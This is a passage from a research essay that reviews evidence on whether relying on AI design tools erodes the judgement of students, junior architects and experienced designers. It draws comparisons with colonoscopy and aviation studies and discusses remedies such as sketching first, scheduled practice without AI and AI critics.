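The 12 developers in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. The developers who handed their errors to the AI scored lowest and were also the slowest. The seven who asked it only about concepts ran into many errors but fixed them themselves.

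The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't prove that asking questions raises scores. More capable or curious developers may have asked better questions and would have done well anyway. The highest average also comes from just two people. Those two let the AI produce the work and then made sure they understood it, which is close to reviewing an AI-generated design. If larger experiments found the same result, it would suggest that learners can acquire some judgement without generating everything themselves, as advocates of learning by evaluating hope.

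An experiment that Yao describes is better evidence that the type of help matters, because the researchers chose which type students received. Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school mathematics students an ordinary ChatGPT interface and others an AI tutor that offered hints. The ordinary interface raised practice grades by 48 per cent but lowered grades in a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. The tutor also raised practice grades, without the same loss in the exam.

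A design student could ask for hints too, such as what might go wrong with a staircase, instead of a finished plan. But a mathematics tutor can check its hints against a known answer. Design tools sometimes give explanations that don't match their own designs, so a student who learns from those explanations may pick up mistakes.

Students in Singapore described one way of catching such mistakes. *SuperSkillsStack* (Huang and Poon, 2026) analysed written reflections from 80 teams on a human-centred design course. The teams studied real places, including clinics, parks and public transport, and interviewed or observed the people who used them, though the course was not an architecture studio. They could choose whether and when to use AI.

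The teams said AI helped them brainstorm, organise their research and define the problem, and that they used what they had seen on their site visits to spot errors in its suggestions. For example, a team that has watched people queue at a clinic can tell when an AI-generated diagram puts the queue in the wrong place. The visits gave these students knowledge that did not come from the AI or depend on generating designs. Comparing suggestions with a real place may also have helped them remember their own priorities, unlike Humbi Song's students, who described forgetting theirs after starting from AI-generated images. Krajcer's students worked at home and had to use ChatGPT for half of their concepts, which may partly explain why so many of them asked it for a complete answer.

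Huang and Poon conclude that AI speeds up students' thinking without replacing their creativity. They found signs of "taste", meaning the ability to evaluate and refine ideas, in every team's reflection. However, the teams had been asked to describe when AI did not work well and what they did about it, so almost any complete answer would show some evaluation. The study makes a good case that students can use AI actively. But it didn't measure how many errors the teams missed and had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show that the students' judgement developed as well as it would have otherwise.

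### Learning on the job

Designers keep learning after they graduate, largely by having their work corrected. A senior architect might ask a junior for three ways to arrange an entrance, reject two and explain why the third needs a wider lobby. The junior redraws it and brings it back. After a few years of this, the junior can predict many of the senior architect's objections.

A generative design tool can produce the three entrances in a minute, so the senior may not ask the junior at all. Or the junior may get the options from the tool and pass them on. The senior can still correct them, but the junior never had to decide where the doors should go and may not understand what was wrong. Mehta similarly fears that juniors will accept AI's proposals without having learned to produce their own, and so won't recognise the proposals' limits.

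Yao cites Beane's research on a similar change in surgery. When hospitals introduced surgical robots, the expert surgeon controlled the operation from a console and needed less help from trainees, so the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to learn.

Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. The lawyers drafted better documents with AI. When they later worked without it, the seniors who had used AI did better than a control group, but the juniors on average did not. The juniors who had used AI had more good scores and more poor ones than juniors in the control group. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster, but did the work that others would have learned from. A design firm that looked only at its juniors' average performance could miss both effects.

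Some people in architecture expect juniors to benefit from AI because it handles busywork and lets them contribute more meaningful work, according to AIA Architect's *The next generation of architects is entering a profession in flux* (September 2026). Many firms in the article also describe efforts to give new staff experience of larger projects and connect them with mentors. A junior who spends less time formatting drawings and more time in design meetings could well learn faster.

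How much juniors lose when AI does the busywork depends largely on what counts as busywork. A junior probably learns little from numbering doors on a drawing, but may learn a lot from trying ten positions for a staircase and finding that eight don't fit. Both tasks can be tedious, and a firm in a hurry might give both to an AI system. The article reports people's impressions and doesn't measure how juniors spend their time or what they learn.

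Many graduates may miss out on this training for reasons unrelated to AI. The American Institute of Architects' index of firms' billings has shown a three-and-a-half-year downturn. Bryan C. Lee Jr., president of the National Organization of Minority Architects, told AIA Architect that firms with less work find it harder to hire and to devote resources to training and mentoring. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has found that architecture graduates have one of the highest unemployment rates of any college major.

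The downturn began around the start of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the timing of a fall in junior hiring whether the downturn or AI caused it. It would be better to compare firms with similar amounts of work that do and don't use AI for ideation, and record who produces the early options in each. If juniors at the AI-using firms produced fewer options and received fewer corrections, the weak market could not easily explain the difference.

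A recovery in construction would bring back some of the jobs, but it might not bring back the teaching that junior architects got in them. AIA Architect reports that more than a third of architects are over 60, so many of the architects best able to correct a junior's work will retire while today's graduates are still learning to design.

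## Do established experts lose their judgement when they stop practising?

Most of the architects and engineers who now oversee AI systems learned to design without them. They have the judgement that today's graduates may never acquire, but they could lose it if they stop generating designs.

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows experienced designers through months or years of AI use and then tests their judgement without it. *Vibe to Code* (2026) studied interface designers with 10 or more years of practice who had used generative AI professionally for six months or longer, but it examined how they worked with AI, not how well they judged designs without it. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised trial of AI design tools, recommends longer field studies, mainly to see whether the tools keep saving time.

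The evidence therefore comes from other kinds of work and applies to design only by analogy. Evidence about AI use is also limited. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note that early studies of AI users don't establish that any decline persists once people stop getting help from AI.

### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how people lose skills they don't use. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, their average performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who ranked 50th out of 100 at the end of training would then perform like the person who had ranked 92nd.

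People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks requiring accuracy than on those requiring speed. They lost less on natural tasks, such as typing, than on artificial ones, such as mazes. They also seemed to lose less on tests where they had to recognise something rather than recall it.

These findings support conflicting predictions about design. The ability to judge a building should fade quickly because the task is cognitive and calls for accuracy, but it should also last because the task is a natural one. An architect choosing between two layouts can see both, much as in a recognition test. Noticing that a plan has no second escape route is closer to recall, because nothing on the drawing reminds the architect to look for one. Experts who stop designing might therefore still be able to pick the better of two layouts long after they have begun to overlook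 what is missing from both.

Experts probably lose less skill than the average suggests. Arthur and colleagues write that the most important influence on how well people retain a skill appears to be overlearning, which means continuing to practise after first getting something right. About 88 per cent of their results came from laboratory studies, and few laboratory volunteers have practised a task as much as an architect with 20 years' experience.

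*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on a much larger set of 457 reports, all about skills that involve movement. After about six and a half months without practice, people had lost half of the accuracy they had gained, and after about 13 months they had lost half of the speed. This supports the earlier finding that accuracy fades faster than speed, but it may not apply to reviewing drawings, which involves little movement.

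In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An architect who delegated ideation for ten years might likewise struggle to lay out a house. But Lenharo doesn't report whether the accountants could still spot a mistake in somebody else's accounts.

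### What airline pilots kept

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

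In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call the aviation research the best-established template for how automation affects experts. If designers follow the same pattern, an architect who delegates for years might still draw well but no longer notice when a plan doesn't work. Firms that worried only about their staff's manual drawing would then be protecting the skill that fades more slowly.

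However, Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots started using automation, so the pilots may always have found the thinking harder and lost nothing. Unlike Casner and colleagues, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) concluded that heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

Casner's pilots also did worse on the thinking tasks if their minds wandered more while the automation was flying. Supervising attentively may therefore help preserve a skill, although pilots who are better at these tasks may simply find it easier to concentrate.

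### The colonoscopy study

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling from AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A clear measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

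Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

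| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The fall in the detection rate was statistically significant, but patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. Other differences between the patients could still have affected it, since the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases.

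The doctors were also much busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its national screening programme, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Busy doctors may spend less time looking, so the fall could reflect haste rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor looked.

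Critics also point to the last two rows of the table, neither of which shows a statistically significant fall. Margondai and colleagues consider this difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weaker than it sounds for the total number of adenomas, which fell by 20 per cent, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Doctors found as many of the more dangerous advanced adenomas as before. That is reassuring, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

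In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered detection on days with and without AI. But so could doctors becoming less careful, so we can't tell from this figure what caused the drop.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten how to find adenomas. They performed colonoscopies throughout, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for AI to draw a box on the screen could keep waiting when AI is off, but might drop the habit after a week without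 it.

Several doctors and researchers responded in the journal. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field needed trials to determine whether the effect was real.

### Results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested doctors after they had stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and measured how often they found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 mm across.

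| Colonoscopies in which doctors found such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest that the decline in Poland may have been an effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI.

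This doesn't rule out deskilling among the experienced doctors. Given the uncertainty in the trial, their true rate in the last phase could have been from about 23 to 31 per cent. A drop from 28 to 23 would be nearly as large as the one in Poland.

The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Some doctors disliked the software's warning sound, and the experienced ones may never have relied on the software enough to lose any skill. They also performed about 174 colonoscopies each after they stopped using it, so their average results could have hidden an early drop in performance before they got back into practice.

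*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, far more than the Polish study, but was not randomised.

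The Japanese result doesn't fit easily with the idea of a temporary effect, because the centre used AI throughout. If exposure to AI made doctors careless at other times, detection should have dropped there too. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors can improve with experience over three years, which could hide such a drop.

The medical evidence for deskilling is weak overall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

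Some hospital staff believe they are losing their judgement. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), clinical staff describe becoming less sharp at planning by hand and checking quality. One physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." This physicist could still see a problem but had become less sure of being right. A reviewer with the same doubts may approve a bad design even though they can still tell it is bad.

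### Checking and generating

In the colonoscopy studies, the software helped doctors search for polyps, and the researchers tested that same skill. An architect who delegates ideation to AI no longer generates layouts but still looks for faults in them. The Polish doctors are more like an architect who uses AI to highlight faults in a plan, so their results are better evidence about AI that checks designs than about AI that generates them.

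Satellite navigation may be a closer comparison. Drivers who use it still see every street but no longer work out the route, just as an architect can look at fifty layouts without working one out. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Dahmani and Bohbot which found that habitual users had worse spatial memory and that it declined more steeply over three years. This is a correlation, though, and people whose sense of direction is failing may use navigation more for that reason.

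Other tools don't seem to have harmed people's skills. Margondai and colleagues also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students with calculators still have to decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might have a different effect because it also does the composing, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support.

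### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic argument for expecting experts to decline when they stop practising. In the industrial plants she describes, engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over if it fails. Handling a failure is the hardest part of the job, but an operator who has spent months watching has had little practice at running the plant. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, arguing that the more the system can do, the less prepared its overseer is when it matters most.

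Designers have to act more often than control room operators. A plant may run for months without trouble, while an architect reviewing generated layouts will probably find something to reject every day. That could change as AI tools improve. An architect who has approved 200 sound staircases in a row is likely to look less closely at the next one.

Design decisions are also less urgent. A pilot may have seconds to respond, but an architect can usually take a few days, run a simulation or ask a colleague. Experts who have become slow can therefore still do the job, and some may have time to relearn what they have forgotten. But the extra time only helps experts who know they need it.

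Architects are worse off in another respect, because they get no warning when a generated plan has a dead-end corridor, whereas a pilot usually hears an alarm when the autopilot disconnects. The extra time helps only once the architect has noticed the problem.

Bainbridge's point about the hardest interventions applies to design almost unchanged. Suppose an AI tool proposes fifty layouts for a clinic on an awkward site, and none of them works. A person then has to design the clinic, on the kind of site the tool can't handle. An architect who hasn't generated a building for ten years may see that all fifty layouts fail but be unable to produce a better one. With a deadline approaching, that architect may approve the least bad layout, and the client would get a poor building even though the architect's judgement was intact.

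### Reasons to expect judgement to last

An architect who has walked through hundreds of dark corridors may always be able to recognise one on a plan. The research on overlearning and recognition tests supports this, as does the finding that pilots could still scan their instruments. But none of this research involved designers, and recognising familiar faults is only part of reviewing a design.

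Reviewing is also a form of practice. The Japanese doctors kept searching for adenomas and continued to find them. But they could learn from laboratory tests on the tissue they removed, and architects seldom get such prompt feedback. Arthur and colleagues note that earlier research has linked skill loss to missing or inadequate feedback. Practice at evaluating was evidently not enough for Berg's circus managers. Most had once been creators, but the managers predicted audiences' responses no better than the public did.

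The most practical argument that experts keep their judgement is that senior architects have long reviewed juniors' work while producing few first drafts themselves. Firms have relied on this arrangement for generations, and they probably wouldn't have if it regularly led to disaster. But nobody seems to have compared the judgement of these architects with that of people their age who kept generating designs, so a gradual decline could have gone unnoticed.

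Reviewing a junior's work is also easier in some ways than reviewing an AI system's. The senior can ask why the stair is there and get an answer from someone who has tried putting it elsewhere. The senior will also have made many of the same mistakes. A senior who reviews as Quist did, by sketching a better version over the student's drawing, is still generating designs.

Delegation could even improve judgement by freeing time for it. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish deferring to AI from what they call skill reallocation. Doctors who leave some of the searching to AI might pay more attention to parts of the bowel that are hard to see, or to deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills people need when the AI fails.

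The letter contains no measurements of where doctors' attention went. For architects, the benefit depends on how firms use the hours they save. An architect who spends those hours tracing every escape route may become a better reviewer, but if the firm takes on twice as many projects, the architect will have no more time to check each building than before.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Experts can also get worse at judging designs without losing any skill, because the designs change. An engineer who has checked steel frames for 30 years may be as good at it as ever, yet not know how an AI-generated lattice is likely to fail. This outdated knowledge would need a different remedy from deskilling, because the engineer would learn nothing about lattices from more practice with ordinary frames.

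The drone study shows how hard it can be to recognise when experts have lost their judgement. The aerospace professionals who preferred a conventional drone may have known from experience that conventional shapes are more reliable, or they may have applied lessons from older aircraft that were no longer true.

Generating designs by hand offers limited protection against this problem. An architect who designs the same type of house every year stays in practice but learns little about unfamiliar types. A colleague who reviews unfamiliar AI-generated houses, and later finds out which ones leaked, could learn more about those types.

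Reviewers' knowledge of the AI tool also goes out of date. For example, an architect might learn that a tool often leaves too little headroom above the stairs, and always check there first. If the next version gets the headroom right but runs pipes through the beams, the architect will be as careful as before but will start by checking the wrong place.

Researchers could separate outdated knowledge from deskilling by testing experts every few years on both familiar and new types of design. For example, if an engineer who used to find nine out of ten faults in steel frames now finds six, that suggests deskilling, provided the tests were equally hard and allowed the same time. If the engineer still finds nine in steel frames but only four in lattices, the problem is more likely to be unfamiliarity with lattices. A firm that tested its engineers only on steel frames would miss this problem.

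## What could keep designers' judgement sound when AI generates the designs?

If a firm's tests show that its reviewers are getting worse, it needs a remedy. Researchers have proposed several, from sketching a solution before opening the AI tool to having a second AI system do the checking. These remedies don't all address the same problem. More design practice could help an expert whose skills are fading, but not one who has ten minutes to review fifty layouts.

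### Designing first, then looking

The simplest remedy is for designers to work out their own solution before they see the AI's. An architect with a narrow plot might spend half an hour sketching a house before asking the AI for fifty designs. While sketching, the architect learns that the stairs fit along only one wall, and so knows to check the stairs in every generated plan.

This could help with all three problems. Experts stay in practice, learners have failures of their own to remember, and reviewers understand the problem better before they start reviewing. Reviewers also have an alternative that didn't come from the tool. An engineer who recalculates a structure independently benefits in much the same way.

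The closest experimental support comes from Berg's laboratory study, in which people judged better after generating ideas. However, they were predicting what consumers would like rather than looking for faults.

Besides the extra half-hour, the main drawback is the risk of fixation. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026) describes design students who drew an idea first and then used AI to confirm it. Some kept generating images until one matched what they had already imagined. An architect who did this would learn little from the fifty layouts. Drawing three rough plans instead of one careful plan might reduce the risk.

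### Sketches as prompts

Those students were trying out SketchifAI, a tool that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues built to get people drawing before the AI shows them anything. The researchers worry that students who type a prompt and get a polished picture skip the thinking that sketching involves.

Nine students each designed mascots for three apps, such as a hiking app, in three 20-minute sessions. They prompted an AI image tool with text in one session, with a drawing in another, and with a drawing plus a few descriptive tags in the third. They used the AI's images as inspiration and drew their own ideas on paper. Two experts assessed the ideas without knowing how the students had prompted the tool.

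The students produced 68 ideas when they prompted with drawings, 55 with text and 54 with drawings and tags. The researchers estimated how likely it was that each kind of sketching really beat text, where 50 per cent would mean no evidence either way:

| Chance of beating text prompts on | Drawing alone | Drawing and tags |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 74% | 45% |
| Variety | 34% | 58% |
| Originality | 28% | 6% |
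| Meeting the brief | 30% | 65% |

Adding tags probably made the ideas less original, which is the clearest result in the table. The students also enjoyed prompting with drawings alone much less than prompting with text, and found it harder to convey what they wanted.

When students drew, SketchifAI deliberately kept its images rough to leave room for interpretation. It turned one student's snail into a two-legged creature, part tortoise and part bird. The researchers explained the roughness only at the end, and some students had mistaken it for technical glitches. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues now suggest that tools should tell users when a difficulty is intentional.

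The hidden instruction that kept the images rough applied only to the two sketching versions, so the look of the images could explain any difference from text. More importantly, the study didn't test the students' judgement. Sketch prompts might help prevent never-skilling, because they make learners commit to a shape before the AI does, but these results give little reason to expect it.

### Regular practice without AI

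Pilots can switch off the autopilot and fly by hand to stay in practice. A design firm could similarly set aside some projects for its designers to do without AI, mainly so they don't lose their skills.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system which divides work between people and AI should "perhaps occasionally" give people tasks it would otherwise have given to AI, purely to maintain their skills. They want to avoid a future in which people can delegate work but can't judge the result. They have not tested the idea.

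Casner's pilots had more trouble with the thinking than with the controls, so a firm's architects would do better to spend this time planning a building for an awkward site than tracing plans by hand. Awkward sites are also where they are most likely to have to take over from the AI. They could then get some feedback by running the same daylight and overheating simulations on their own plan and the AI's best one.

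One day a month is about 5 per cent of working time, so a firm with 20 designers would lose the equivalent of one full-time designer. A firm that competes on price will be tempted to cancel the practice whenever it gets busy. It's also unclear whether one day is enough.

### Protecting apprenticeship

A day a month is certainly too little for juniors, who have not yet learned the skill. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people often become experts by repeating narrow tasks, which AI is likely to take over first. They consider watching an AI system work too passive for juniors.

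They propose instead that the system track what each junior can do and assign tasks slightly beyond it. The AI could provide a template or part of the work, then help less as the junior improves. A junior architect might begin by completing a staircase whose landings the AI has placed, then design a whole staircase, and eventually an entrance hall.

This proposal is also untested. The school experiment by Bastani and colleagues offers some support, because students whose AI tutor gave hints avoided the drop in exam grades that came from using ordinary ChatGPT. *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* (2026) applies a similar principle to design, with an AI mentor meant to make people reflect on their work instead of giving them answers.

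A computer can mark a mathematics student's answers to check whether they are ready for harder problems, but a person has to judge whether a junior architect's staircase is good. The scheme would therefore still take up senior architects' time. The firm also pays to train people who may leave for a competitor.

### Skilled people who check too little

Even people with the skill to judge AI's work don't always check it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, including students and working professionals. The users said they checked its work less when they were short of time, when the task seemed unimportant, or when the AI had been reliable so far. One said of rushed work, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality."

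The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't reveal. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 such faults.

Skill helped programmers fix hidden faults. Those who rated themselves as advanced fixed 8 of 14, while beginners fixed 2 of 12. But there were only seven advanced programmers, and they still handed in six faulty programs. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary the deadline or the stakes, so the evidence that these matter comes from what the programmers said. One explained that the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem to need as much effort.

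People who missed a fault seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did more than run the required checks, but often the extra step, such as running the supplied example again, couldn't have exposed the fault.

After the first three tasks, everyone saw how their solutions had done. They did better in the second round:

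| Hidden faults for which programmers | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 33 of 36 | 32 of 35 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 18 of 36 | 22 of 35 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 15 of 36 | 20 of 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 of 36 | 19 of 35 |
| Fixed it | 10 of 36 | 18 of 35 |

The programmers checked about as often as before but recognised many more faults. Learning what they had missed may have helped, but they had also had more practice by then, and the study had no comparison group without feedback.

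A firm could give its reviewers similar feedback by planting faults in some AI-generated designs and telling them afterwards which faults they missed. This would help keep skilled reviewers attentive and show learners what to look for. However, somebody would have to create the faults and make sure nobody builds the faulty designs.

The benefit of a warning may not last. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a fault-free task in between. This is weak evidence, because the second figure comes from six people and some faults were much harder to find than others. If the same is true of architects, planting one fault a year would do very little.

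### Reasons before approval

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest requiring experts to explain their verdicts in writing or to carry out a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the design has already failed and list the likely causes. An architect reviewing a clinic's design might write that rain came in at the back door and that patients couldn't find the reception desk, then check the plan for both problems.

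A forecast like this addresses the programmers' most common weakness, choosing the wrong thing to check. It mainly helps skilled people who would otherwise skim. Someone who never learned how buildings fail will write a poor forecast. A forecast also can't help a reviewer who finds the evidence but misreads it, as happened with five of the programmers' faults.

The forecast might take 15 minutes, which is practical for one building but not for every door handle. Tomašev and colleagues propose avoiding approval fatigue by having the system prompt for reasons only when it is uncertain or the task is critical.

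An AI system's uncertainty is a poor trigger for a forecast on its own, because the system may not detect its own mistakes. The programmers' hidden faults had all passed the automatic checks. A firm can also decide in advance which parts of a building are critical, such as escape routes, and ask for a forecast every time someone approves one.

Reviewers might also have an AI system write their reasons. Listing criteria may have made Berg's participants worse at spotting the best idea, so forecasts probably work better for safety reviews than for choosing an early concept.

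### Changing what reviewers see

The way designs are presented is easy to change and can matter a great deal, as it did for the students who chose better drones from figures than from pictures. A firm could show reviewers the plans, sections and performance figures and ask them to record a choice before they see any renderings. Reviewers who then changed their minds would have to say why. An engineer could still reject a drone that looked hard to repair, but would have to give that reason instead of just preferring a familiar shape.

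The display could also list what nobody has tested. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this for programming tools, because people often treat a passed check as proof that everything works. A generated layout might come with a note that the tool has simulated daylight but not noise.

These changes improve the conditions for review, but they don't give reviewers any practice. They can also lead to new mistakes, since reviewers who see figures first may neglect what the figures don't cover.

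### Letting AI judge the designs

The main alternative to preserving human judgement is to rely on it less. If an AI system can judge designs as well as an expert, it could check all fifty layouts without getting tired, and people losing the skill would matter less.

In *AI Judges in Design*, Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026) tested this on hundreds of milk frother sketches that two human experts had already rated from 1 to 6. The researchers showed AI models nine examples with the experts' ratings, then had them rate the rest. In the run that the paper reports in full, the best model's creativity ratings differed from one expert's by 1.08 points on average. The two experts' ratings differed from each other by 1.26.

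This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts hardly agreed about creativity (their ratings had a correlation of only 0.21). They agreed most about usefulness, where the AI models fell far short of matching them. This is partly because Edwards and colleagues compared the models with how well the experts agreed with each other, which sets a higher standard for usefulness.

But the models also struggled when rating how well a second set of sketches, of smartphone holders, suited the manufacturing process. A third expert passed all nine of the researchers' statistical tests of agreement with the other two, while the best model passed an average of 5 with one expert and 7.3 with the other. These OpenAI models are now old, and newer ones may do better. *Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity* (2025) cautions more generally that a model's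 ratings can match people's without showing the reasoning and biases behind them.

AI evaluators have also had trouble with graphic design. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared AI-generated posters, logos and similar work on qualities such as typography and colour. None of the nine ready-made AI systems tested agreed with the majority of designers more than 55 per cent of the time. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for a single designer and 50 per cent for random guessing.

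AI evaluators seem to be better at comparing design tools than at comparing single designs. In *BrickBench* (2026), AI agents designed toy-brick models. An AI judge and 102 online raters agreed on which agent was better in 34 of 36 pairs of agents. Each comparison drew on many brick models, so errors in judging individual ones could cancel out. An AI evaluator might therefore give a company good advice about which design tool to buy and still be unreliable at choosing between two posters.

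### Using AI to find faults

An AI system can also point out faults for a person to confirm or reject. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) tested GPT-4 on finding usability problems in screenshots of two apps. GPT-4 found 73 per cent of the known problems in one and 77 per cent in the other, while five experienced evaluators together found 57 and 63 per cent. The evaluators found fewer problems as they went on, but GPT-4's performance held steady.

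GPT-4 was weaker at noticing problems that span several screens, such as a button whose meaning changes from one page to the next. The percentages also leave out false alarms, and the prompts made these more likely by asking for at least two problems under each of ten headings. Someone still has to decide which of the reported problems are real.

*CritiqueCrew* (2026) tested whether critiques help professionals. Twenty-four interface designers had 20 minutes to fix about 16 planted problems in each of two designs. They fixed an average of 9.6 problems with an AI tool that gave critiques from the viewpoints of a user expert, a product manager and an engineer, and 8.0 with an existing AI tool. Even with the better tool, they left about six problems unfixed. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how much either tool helped.

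Critiques may help learners less. In *VizCrit* (2026), undergraduates with little design experience produced better work when the software's feedback offered solutions, but their scores on learning tests didn't differ significantly from those of students who got other kinds of feedback. The solutions may also have made them feel more creative than they were.

A firm that uses an AI critic should probably have reviewers list the faults themselves first. Otherwise they may get used to waiting for the AI's list, much as the Polish doctors may have come to wait for their colonoscopy software. The critic should also come from a different developer than the design tool, because AI judges tend to favour models from their own family. For the same reason, *Enginuity* (2026), a test of how well AI models read engineering diagrams, never lets a model mark its own answers.

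### Who checks the AI evaluators?

Researchers mostly test AI evaluators by comparing them with human experts. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), for example, treats the majority vote of an expert panel as the correct answer. If experts' judgement declines, future panels will supply worse answers, and an AI evaluator that copies their mistakes will get a high score. Relying on AI evaluators would then hide the loss of human judgement without making up for it.

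Developers could keep using ratings from experts who learned to design without AI. Those ratings won't deteriorate, but they will become less relevant as designs change.

Designs can also be checked by means other than expert judgement. Engineers can load a beam until it breaks, simulate a building's temperature or watch people use an app. *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025) shows how such a test can reveal what people miss. Two doctoral students and several AI models judged whether AI-generated CAD models showed the same design as the originals. The students and the AI judges agreed strongly with one another, but only moderately with software that measured the shapes. The students' shared verdict matched a strict engineering test about three-quarters of the time. The researchers would have missed the disagreement with the software if they had compared the AI judges only with people.

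Tests like these can check an AI evaluator's judgement of anything engineers can measure, even if no expert is left to ask. They work less well for taste, where public response is an obvious criterion. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* warns that popularity online can differ sharply from expert judgement, partly because controversy attracts attention.

Somebody also has to decide what to test. Running the Hartford roof's computer model again would only have repeated its error, because the model left out the braces. Knowing to check a roof's bracing is part of design judgement, and a firm that lets AI evaluators judge its designs still needs people with that knowledge.

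### A week in a small office

Suppose a four-person office is designing a boathouse for a rowing club and combines three of these remedies.

On Monday, before anyone opens the AI tool, a senior architect and a junior each spend an hour sketching a plan. The junior puts the boat racks across the width of the shed, then realises that a boat for eight rowers is about 18 metres long and couldn't turn towards the river. They then compare plans for half an hour.

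On Tuesday, the tool generates 40 layouts. Nine have the same fault as the junior's sketch, and the junior spots them all within minutes. The two architects choose a favourite from the rest.

On Wednesday, they each spend half an hour writing down how that building might fail in its first year. The junior predicts that people carrying boats will collide with visitors at the front door, but the plan turns out to keep them apart. The senior predicts that the river will flood the electrical room. The plan puts that room on the ground floor, so they move it upstairs.

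On Thursday, an AI critic from another AI developer reviews the revised plan and makes 12 comments. The architects spend an hour going through them together. Most are trivial or wrong, but one points out that the door of the accessible changing room hits a bench, which neither had noticed.

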